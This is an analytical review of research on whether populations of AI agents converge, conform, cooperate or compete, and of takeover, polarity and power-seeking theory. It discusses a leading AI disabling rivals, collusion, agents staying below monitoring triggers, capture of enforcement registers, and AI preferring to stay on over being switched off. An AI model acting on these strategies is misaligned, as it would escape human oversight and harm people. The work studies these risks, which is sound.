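*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similarly models answer open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. In the main analysis, 25 models answered each of 100 requests 50 times. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your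 iPhone with our".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this likeness and found that much of it comes from answering the same request. Even when two answers to the same request gave clearly different ideas, between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the likeness. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and neither study asked people for metaphors, so we don't know how often people would choose a river.

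Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. A habit that a new prompt can remove is weak evidence of a goal, because an agent with a goal would look for another way to achieve it.

### The case for teams of different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries will come from teams of AI agents that approach problems differently. Such a team searches more widely and can include both cautious and speculative members. It is also slower to give up on an unpopular idea. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few dissenters kept studying bacteria until decisive evidence arrived in the 1980s. A community of copies of one researcher might have dropped the idea all at once.

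Singer and Garzino Demo draw on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution until it gets stuck, then hands it to the next. The best individual solvers tend to resemble one another and get stuck in the same places, so a varied group can beat them. But the theorem assumes that for any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it. Models that share blind spots may break that assumption, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a team of models from five companies may be less varied than it looks. Singer and Garzino Demo think that current multi-agent systems fall short of what they have in mind.

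If a variety of systems discovers more than similar systems do, developers have a commercial reason to keep their systems different. That would make an ecosystem of these systems less likely to become a single agent, but only as long as variety is more profitable than running more copies of the best model.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Copies can also become more alike through contact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents running on the same model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Yet with each of the four models tested, the whole population came to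 use a single letter. Populations of up to 200 agents did the same.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Testing a single copy before it had met others would therefore have shown no bias. M gained its advantage from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had met the other letter both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and had also met the other letter both times, chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, M had 56% of the choices, and successful matches then added to its lead.

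Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied larger populations. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then ran simulations with those probabilities. Chance affected the outcome less as populations grew, until every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The population size needed for this ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The chosen word could differ between models. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. An industry running on two base models might therefore divide into two very uniform populations.

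A replication suggests that copies of a model need little negotiation to agree. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 small open-weight models on the naming game, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first letter in a list that every agent had seen in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those models took 75 to 129 encounters to establish a convention, where 50 had been enough before. Simple simulated agents with no preferences took a median of 2,076. The copies still settled on the same letter as one another after the shuffle, so much of their agreement came from a preference they had shared from the start.

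Shared preferences can also give copies influence over people. According to *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a small share of AI agents in a group helped its members agree on expressions that came from people. A moderate share disrupted agreement, and a high share restored it around the agents' own expressions. The agents started with similar wording and seldom changed it, so they had much the same effect as a voting bloc without needing to plan one.

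### Views that no member favours alone

Conformity can keep a group of copies at an opinion that each of them, asked in a balanced group, would tend to reject. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents running on the same model. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked which of two positions it supported. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability that it chose the first position followed one formula:

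P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first position minus the share that supports the second, β measures how strongly the model follows majorities, and h is its own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first position 60% of the time. If 90% of the group already supports the second position, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The group then stays with the second position for a long time, although every member leans towards the first. If h were 0.3, this leaning would be strong enough to move the group to the first position.

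A group of Gemma 3 27B agents could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the pairs, and a group of ChatGPT agents on about 30%. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group kept the new opinion even though none of its members remembered the earlier exchanges. Someone might therefore need to interfere only briefly to redirect a population of copies.

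Very large groups may behave differently. A majority against the members' leaning can last only when β is above 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that, for some models, β falls below 1 as the group grows, so groups beyond a certain size lose consensus.

Agents that agree in public may also have different instructions. In each simulated discussion in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four fifths of the agents privately opposed the policy. Conformity rates were still between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40. But the dissenters' prompt included an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so some of them agreed because they were following it.

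The largest population observed outside the laboratory is on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports almost the opposite, that agents ignored feedback and that their topics seemed to depend on their underlying model or first prompt. This would suggest that agents on Moltbook are alike because of how people made them rather than because of contact with one another. Both findings are hard to interpret because observers still disagree about the extent of human presence on the site (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026).

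### Copies that fail to cooperate

Likeness is not enough for unity, because copies of the same model can fail to cooperate. Bin Tareaf had copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Copies of Qwen3-4B never cooperated, so each earned 10 points when they could have had 30. Copies of Qwen3-8B, from the same family, cooperated every time.

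One model can also cooperate in one game and not in another. Copies of Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, four players each received 20 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which gave each player 0.4 points for every point in it. By the last round, the copies of Qwen3-32B contributed nothing, so each kept 20 points, although each would have received 32 if all four had contributed everything. Letting players give up points to punish others raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of nine models.

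These results also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation between copies of Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. If the order of a list can change their cooperation this much, the copies don't have much of a common goal, though larger models might be more consistent.

Earlier experiments with a shared resource also went badly. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents tasks such as fishing a lake, where the stock recovered only if they left enough fish behind. They tested 15 models, and even the best preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when a prompt led them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

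Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that greater capability won't solve this by itself. They imagine competing booking systems that make false restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stay empty in places that are officially full. Each system does its own job well, but the result is bad for all of them. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. More capable systems would be better at exploiting a shared resource, but might also be better at agreeing to protect it.

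Acting alike is a handicap in tasks that require members to act differently. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents to each propose a whole number so that the sum would equal a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or one another's numbers, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Ten agents that always propose the same number can produce only multiples of ten, so they could never reach a target of 203. In preliminary trials with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. A lone agent could find the target by repeatedly halving the range, although Riedl didn't compare groups with single agents.

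Riedl then tested three prompts on 200 groups each. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave every agent a persona with an occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". Riedl measured how much the current numbers of any three agents helped predict the group's next error, beyond what trends over time would predict. The typical result was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third, which also led the agents to settle into more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

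But groups with that prompt didn't succeed significantly more often. Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning when they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's results. Riedl had set the goal, so the measure could only detect how well the agents' behaviour fitted together in pursuing it. That isn't evidence that the group would want anything after the game.

### Shared failure or a shared goal

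In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, models make some of the same mistakes. Twenty firms rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviews its top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and it ranked applicants consistently, 75% would get none. Some of these people are poor matches whom any good recruiter would reject, but others are people whom the models misjudge in the same way.

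Intervening on the group would show that the market isn't an agent that wants to keep applicants out, though it may look like one to someone whom all twenty firms reject. If a court ordered one firm to interview the excluded applicants, the other nineteen wouldn't change their rankings to make up for it. A group that aimed to exclude these people would look for another way to do so.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, draw a related distinction between a habit that many agents have and a norm. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same waterhole, but only because the water is there. A regularity counts as a norm only if the members' reactions to one another keep it in place and similar groups could settle on a different one. The twenty firms fail the first requirement, since none reacts to what the others decide. Flint and colleagues' largest populations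 seem to fail the second, because those built on a given model always arrive at the same word. Even a norm doesn't give a group a goal; drivers who all keep to the left, for example, are still going to different places.

Anagnou and Salge also discuss a case that comes closer to a shared goal. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs in a simulated market learned, without any agreement, to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The punishments protected the profits of all the programs, though each was designed to maximize only its own. Similarity alone would not have produced this behavior, because it depended on the programs meeting repeatedly and being able to reduce one another's profits.

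Copies of a model share a goal only if they all want the same state of the world, rather than each wanting a reward for its own work. One copy could then finish what another started without bargaining over how much weight each goal gets. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models rank outcomes more similarly, which is some evidence for such shared values. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better entries when a win would fund an outcome they ranked highly. A more direct experiment would give copies working on unrelated jobs a chance to act against their clients' interests to promote such an outcome, then block some copies and see whether the others did more to compensate.

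Copies of a model can also predict each other by working out what they would do in the other's place, an advantage that different models lack. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who knows that its partner will reason exactly as it does can expect both to cooperate or both to defect, so it has a reason to cooperate. The copies of Qwen3-4B had identical parameters and still defected in every round, so being identical doesn't guarantee this reasoning. A more capable model that recognised its own copies might reason this way. Its copies could then follow a joint plan without most of the contracts and inspections that two different systems would need.

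## Whether competition leaves one winner, and what rules could prevent it

An ecosystem could also end up with one goal if one member defeats the others. That member might outgrow them until they hardly matter, or disable them while it is ahead. Unlike a merger, this wouldn't require the losers' consent, and it could happen even if they ran on different base models from the winner.

### How big a lead has to be

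Suppose two AI developers improve at the same rate, but one is six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable. A six-month lead could therefore make little difference in today's economy but be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

Rivals may also combine against a leader. If one developer has 40% of an industry's computing power and four others have 15% each, the four together have one and a half times as much as the leader. But if the leader's computing power doubles every year while theirs grows by 50%, the leader overtakes all four combined after about 17 months. To stop the leader, they have to combine early, when it may still look harmless.

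Bostrom said a system has a "superpower" if it is substantially better at something, such as hacking or strategic planning, than the rest of the world combined. Drexler points out that only one agent at a time can have a given superpower, and that intelligence alone isn't enough to have one. A system that could break into any computer protected by people might be unable to break into computers protected by systems as capable as itself.

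### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future. They model AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. The first system has a reason to disable any other that might later interfere with it, and the second has a reason to protect itself. In the model, an attack permanently disables any system that hasn't finished its defence, but always fails against one that has.

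Let A be the time an attack takes to prepare, D the time a defence takes, and L the second system's lag behind the leader. The leader can strike A days after it becomes able to plan an attack. The second system is safe L + D days after that same moment, so only one system remains if

A < L + D.

The second system therefore survives only if it prepares its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by a margin larger than the lag. The leader wins whenever preparing the attack takes less time than preparing the defence, or less time than the lag.

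Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability of a single winner. With averages of 60 days for the lag, 6 for an attack and 3 for a defence, a single winner is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3 days, the chance is about 0.3%, but lengthening the lag to 27 days would raise it to 50%. The chance changes this much because the examples use standard deviations of only one to three days, much smaller than anyone's real uncertainty would justify.

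The formula omits the time a system takes to become able to attack or defend, because it delays both systems equally. Bostrom had argued that the course of development matters. He imagined a project with a six-month lead whose AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives its own progress, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader would then be superintelligent three months before the follower's AI began to drive its own progress. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different result because, in their model, only timing decides whether an attack succeeds. They acknowledge that the course of development would matter if success also depended on relative strength, as it does in most conflicts.

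It is unclear whether attack or defence is faster. Suppose a defender's software has 100 flaws and both sides find them at random. If each side finds one, there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. Even if the defender fixes 99, an attacker that has found 50 has an even chance of knowing the remaining flaw. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, but work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggests that the balance may shift towards defence as both invest more. AI could help defenders most if it let them find nearly every flaw.

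Even an attack that would probably succeed may not be worth the risk. Suppose the leader values winning at 100, continued peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It does better by attacking if its chance of success is above 20%. If other systems would punish a failed attack by refusing to trade, reducing the value of failure to 0, the leader would need a chance of success above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest giving AI systems goals with an upper limit, so that they gain less from total victory. If the leader valued winning at only 65, it would need a chance above 67% even without the punishment.

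A system that can't tell whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. If it is behind, its attack succeeds only if A + L < D, and the leader may strike first. Secrecy could therefore help keep the peace, although Fearon found that private information can cause wars. Fearon's states can bargain, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems can't, because a leader could accept concessions and still attack later. If AI systems could make binding deals, a leader might settle for trade, or the rivals might agree to merge.

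Having more rivals also makes total victory harder. A leader with an 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of disabling them all, if the outcomes are independent. They wouldn't be independent if all five ran on one base model or in one company's data centres, since a single flaw could then expose them all. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that having more developers makes it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking systems, or to detect and disable the ones that appear.

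### Why no firm has absorbed the human economy

The human economy has improved its own tools for centuries without acquiring a single goal. Better iron made better machine tools, which made better steam engines, which pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal and ore. World output per person has grown more than tenfold since 1820, yet no firm has come close to absorbing the rest. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about 2.1 million of the world's more than 3 billion workers.

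Firms stop growing partly because, as Coase argued, organising more work internally eventually costs more than buying it. Leaders also find it hard to keep their knowledge secret. Britain tried to protect its lead in textile machinery by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorised how the machines worked, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to build a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island. A leading firm also usually depends on suppliers and customers, which gain from its improvements and make their own.

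States also prevent most firms from attacking one another. The English East India Company, a trading company operating where no state could stop it, had an army of about 200,000 by the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. So the economy is good evidence that recursive improvement can stay divided among many members when a stronger authority limits the use of force. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that could disable one another before any authority could react.

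### Would AI remove the limits on size?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai argues that copies of one AGI might efficiently run a whole economy. He starts from forces that already favour large firms. Some costs are the same however much a firm sells, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they stop adding a profit margin to what they sell each other.

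For example, suppose a monopoly chip maker supplies a monopoly cloud company. An hour of computing costs 2 to provide, all of it for chips, and customers buy 10 − P hours at price P. If the two companies are separate, the chip maker charges 6 per hour and the cloud company charges customers 8. Customers buy 2 hours, so the chip maker earns 8 and the cloud company earns 4. A merged company would charge 6, sell 4 hours and earn 16. The merger raises total profit by a third and lowers the price by a quarter, so customers also gain.

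According to Dai, mergers like this stop short of a single firm because people who want different things are hard to coordinate. A workforce of loyal copies would remove most of that difficulty and keep the advantages of size.

But AI would also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. If AI systems could quickly check a supplier's work and write contracts covering every likely event, firms would have less reason to do the supplier's work themselves. The two monopolies in the example could reach the same price and total profit as a merged firm if the chip maker sold chips at cost and charged the cloud company a fixed fee.

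A single firm would also try fewer ideas. Twelve publishers reportedly turned down the first Harry Potter novel before Bloomsbury accepted it, and in an economy with one publisher, the first rejection might have been final. A giant company could employ editors with different tastes, but copies of one AGI would tend to have the same tastes. Dai's argument is therefore most convincing in industries where coordination matters more than variety, and for states, which can put industries under one AGI by law without first winning in the market.

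### How far apart the competitors are in 2026

So far, followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the leading ones. A company that relied on being the only one with a particular ability would soon lose its advantage.

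This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones internally. In the polarity model, a lag of some months protects the followers only if an attack would take longer than that to prepare. Drexler warned in 2019 that steep progress driven by private tools could open wide gaps between the leader and everyone else. With such progress, a lag of the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability.

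Computing power and money are more concentrated than knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* points out that the firms able to finance or supply AI at scale already dominate technology markets. Microsoft has invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI, whose models reach customers mainly through Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon has committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic and is its main cloud partner. These suppliers control something developers need, as the family that owned the island's only harbour did, but they compete with one another. A developer could lose its independence to one of them even if it kept up in research.

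### Does competition make the survivors alike?

Even if nobody wins outright, competition might eliminate every member that cares about anything except competing. The essayist Scott Alexander made the best-known case for this in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one example, rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a group that gives up art to concentrate on survival displaces the others. Alexander thought that people had kept many of their values because competition had been limited, and that technology could remove some of those limits.

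A small difference in growth rates is enough to make one competitor much larger than another if the competition lasts. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its returns and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on helping people and grows by 18%. The first would be ten times as large as the second after about 137 years. If they grew by 20% and 18% a month instead, it would take a little over 11 years.

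Examples from biology suggest that intense competition can preserve variety. Many species of plankton live side by side in the same water, competing for light and a few nutrients. Variety can persist when being rare is an advantage. In Lake Tanganyika, some fish eat scales off the left side of their prey and others off the right. When one type becomes common, the prey guard that side more carefully, and the rarer type eats better. Similarly, if most AI trading systems used the same strategy, a system designed to exploit that strategy would profit. But both types of fish are adapted to have as many surviving offspring as possible, so the variety is in their methods rather than their goals.

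Survivors that shared a goal in this sense would still compete with each other. Each fish competes to leave its own offspring, and each surviving AI company would pursue its own growth. Selection could remove every other goal and still leave thousands of rivals, much as copies of one model can compete if each copy's goal is a reward for its own work.

Competition can also favour members that keep their promises, since others prefer to deal with them. This works best when members meet repeatedly, can find out how others have behaved, and have roughly equal power. The strongest member still needs allies if the others together are stronger than it, but it has much less reason to care about its reputation if it is stronger than all of them combined.

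Some people hope that AI systems and human communities can cooperate so closely that they form combined systems in which people keep a say. The bacteria that became our mitochondria are a discouraging precedent. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes of their own, and the cell's nucleus controls most of what they do. People could lose their say in a similar way, because a combined system that consulted them less might decide faster and displace one that consulted them more.

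But rules can change what competition rewards. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, before industry had good substitutes for every use. Chemical companies then had a reason to compete to make substitutes.

### The case for divided power, and for shared law

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer an argument for keeping power divided. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't share them. If many survive, about a tenth will share them, and people might retain some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could still die as bystanders in a long war between such systems. The argument also assumes that the systems' values are independent. If all the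 systems ran on the same base model, having a hundred of them might give people little better odds than having one.

Robin Hanson thinks people should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about whether they share human values. In a passage that Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Hanson compares people in a world of much more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need its inhabitants to respect their property. If the laws that protected people's property also governed dealings among the robots, people could live well on their savings. The robots would presumably hesitate to weaken laws that protected them from one another.

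Dai's reply, that AIs able to merge wouldn't need law to keep the peace among themselves, applies fully only once all the powerful AIs have merged, because two remaining blocs would still have disputes to settle. A more immediate problem is that a law can protect one group and exclude another. Slaveholders in the American South had courts and secure property rights, and the law treated the people they enslaved as property. Property law also doesn't stop one member of the protected group from buying everything the others own.

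### Competing services and defences built in advance

Drexler relies more on competition among AI services. He expects collusion to fail when there are many systems, when a single defector can expose the rest, and when the systems differ in their history, information and purposes. Collusion is also harder if each system decides only once, without seeing most of what the others do. He argues that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway, since varied systems that check one another give more reliable answers. A system clever enough to infer that others exist would also infer that some are unlike it and that conspiring with them is risky.

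Today's industry meets these conditions only in part, since Claude models review one another's code and some AI agents share findings over long projects.

Drexler proposes preparing defences in advance against AI systems that turn out to be hostile anyway. Highly capable AI services would first simulate attacks and defences under conditions that favour the attacker. Security services would then adopt the defences that had won by a wide margin, watch for threatening physical capabilities, and keep enough resources to stop them. In the polarity model, defenders would finish the defence before the leader could begin its attack, so the lag would no longer matter. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. But the plan works only if the defenders have very capable AI before any attacker does, and if people accept surveillance by whoever runs the security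 services.

### Rules for an economy of AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, also designed four layers of protection for markets in which AI agents trade:

- Market design: every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, and puts down a deposit before taking on high-risk work. It loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds its actions malicious or negligent.
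- Safety of each agent: before entering the market, an agent has to meet standards such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised person tells it to.
- Monitoring: people and automated systems look for sudden jumps in ability, concentrations of power and possible collusion.
- Regulation: courts assign liability, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and regulators prevent any agent, owner or group from gaining too much power or computing capacity.

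Several of these measures would make it harder for one member to win. If an agent began to monopolise computing power or create new agents unusually fast, the market would automatically isolate it and limit its resources. Analysts would search transaction records for signs of collusion, such as supposedly independent agents trading in circles or fixing prices. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret because agents could otherwise stay just below them.

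Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, though they admit that risks are often hard to estimate beforehand. The layers also protect well only if they tend not to fail together, and they might if the agents and their monitors ran on the same model. A winner is most likely to emerge in a laboratory that uses its strongest model only for its own research. The laboratory doesn't need to send that model into any market, so the market's rules would not reach it.

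### Antitrust law and the slowdown lawsuit

Antitrust law already restricts some ways of becoming the only winner. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and unfair methods of gaining or keeping a monopoly. It allows a firm to win by making a better product, so a developer that outgrew its rivals through its own research might not break any rule. An AI developer could also gain a decisive lead in much less time than an antitrust case can take. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the company's break-up in 1911.

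The same law can hinder cooperation on safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four paying chatbot users filed on 18 September on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. According to the suit, most of the coordination happened on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

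The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But developers have little reason to slow down alone. Senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. In Salib's stag hunt, an agreement would assure each developer that the others were stopping too, but the plaintiffs say the law forbids such an agreement.

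The executives' public statements may not amount to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to support a claim that there was one. If there was an agreement, its safety benefits might not excuse it. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would encourage cheap work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, refusing to accept that competition itself was harmful.

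The plaintiffs also argue on safety grounds that self-interested companies shouldn't settle such questions in private deals. A pact among the leading companies could protect the public, but it could also protect those companies from newcomers. In his essay, Amodei asked the American government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. As mediator, the government could limit what the companies agreed to.

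The agreement's effect on the number of winners would depend on whom it bound. If only the leaders slowed down, others would catch up, which makes a single winner less likely in the polarity model. If the leaders could also force everyone else to slow down, together they would become something like a single decision-maker for the pace of AI.

### Is the enforcer itself a singleton?

Every rule against domination needs someone to enforce it. A critic can object that a body strong enough to stop any member from taking over has, in effect, already taken over. Alexander accepted this conclusion and hoped for a benevolent superintelligence that would protect human values from competition.

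But an enforcer can be stronger than each member without being stronger than all of them together. Suppose it has 20% of a system's total strength and ten members have 8% each. It can stop any two members acting together, but all ten combined are four times as strong as it is and could remove it. The enforcer is not a singleton, because its rivals can stop it. The arrangement fails if one member outgrows the enforcer and the others don't help the enforcer, or if the members can't act together when the enforcer abuses its power.

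Some rules work without a central enforcer. Members of the Montreal Protocol restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stay out. In 2018, scientists reported that someone was apparently producing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public. But finding and stopping the violation took several years, and the violators gained little more than cheaper insulating foam. A developer that secretly broke a limit on AI for that long might become too strong for the others to punish.

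Even a singleton enforcer wouldn't have to impose one goal, just as a national government doesn't have to. The objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about concentrated power than as an argument that the ecosystem must become one agent.

The scheme proposed by Tomašev and colleagues needs some central infrastructure, such as a register of agents' identities, and they warn that powerful people or a group of AI agents could capture it and use it as a weapon. Human enforcers offer some protection because a ruler depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, but automated enforcers might obey whoever controlled them. Dividing the register, the monitoring and the power to shut agents down among separate bodies would make capture harder. However, those bodies would have to agree before they could act, and the competitor in the lead might need only days to attack.

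## What instrumental convergence implies for a system with many goals

An ecosystem that avoids mergers, takeovers and an all-powerful enforcer keeps its many goals, but instrumental convergence is still relevant to it. The thesis is about what an agent does in pursuit of a goal, and much of the argument for it applies to each member individually. Some of the argument applies even to groups with no common goal.

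### Which premises need a single agent

The argument that AI will seek power has four premises:

- Something has a final goal and acts on it.
- The goal is open-ended, so more resources would nearly always serve it better.
- Whatever has the goal plans ahead, so it considers means that serve the goal only indirectly.
- Resources help enough to be worth the cost and risk of getting them.

None of these four conditions has to hold for the ecosystem as a whole. If one firm in a thousand meets all four, it will seek resources, whatever the other 999 want. The ecosystem's degree of unity affects how much capability supports this resource-seeking and what restrains it.

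In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people often move too quickly from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. The claim that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity is a further step. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

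One person's goals restrain each other because the same mind weighs them all before acting. Goals that belong to different members of an ecosystem don't automatically restrain each other. A firm that cares only about money decides without asking a charity that cares about fairness, unless a law, contract or veto gives the charity a say. So Thorstad's point is a reason to build AI systems that each care about several things, but a weaker reason to trust an ecosystem whose members each care about one.

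Restraint may also weaken when an organisation divides a job among many agents. Researchers at Anthropic simulated an AI consultancy and an AI software team, and found that groups of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known formal support for the thesis. In a simple example of the idea, an AI can either let someone switch it off or stay on and then choose between mapping the seabed and translating poems. These three outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in six ways. Being off comes first in two of the rankings, so the AI does better by staying on in the other four.

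The proof takes each goal that favours being off and swaps the values it gives to "off" and "map the seabed", which produces a goal that favours staying on. Each goal that favours being off has its own partner of this kind, and the goals that put poems first also favour staying on, so the goals that favour being off can't outnumber the rest. The same reasoning applies whenever one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, plus something more.

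Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it roughly as the value an agent could get from its position if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. If each ending has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent with only one available ending can expect 0.5. An agent that can choose the better of two can expect 0.67, and one that can choose the best of a hundred can expect 0.99. In the video game Pac-Man, most possible goals have nothing to do with the score, but staying alive still helps with most of them, because a dead player can reach only one final screen.

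A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result beyond perfect agents to decision-makers that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings would change which outcome they pick. The counting argument can therefore apply to a group, even one without a group goal. Suppose a council chooses among the three endings by a rule that treats them all alike, so that swapping two endings in every member's ranking also swaps them in the outcome. Across all the ways of relabelling the endings, the council chooses "off" a third of the time and stays on otherwise. This holds even if the members disagree completely, or if their majority preferences form a cycle that they settle by lot.

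The argument for instrumental convergence does require a decision rule that treats possible outcomes alike. A veto rule doesn't meet this condition because it favours the status quo. If every member of a council has a veto, the council will tend to leave a machine as it is, whether it is on or off.

### From possible goals to actual ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorems, which cover only perfect decisions in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. The theorems give equal weight to every way of reassigning values to outcomes, although designers try to choose good goals. They also don't establish when seeking power takes it away from others, which is what people fear. The researchers only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

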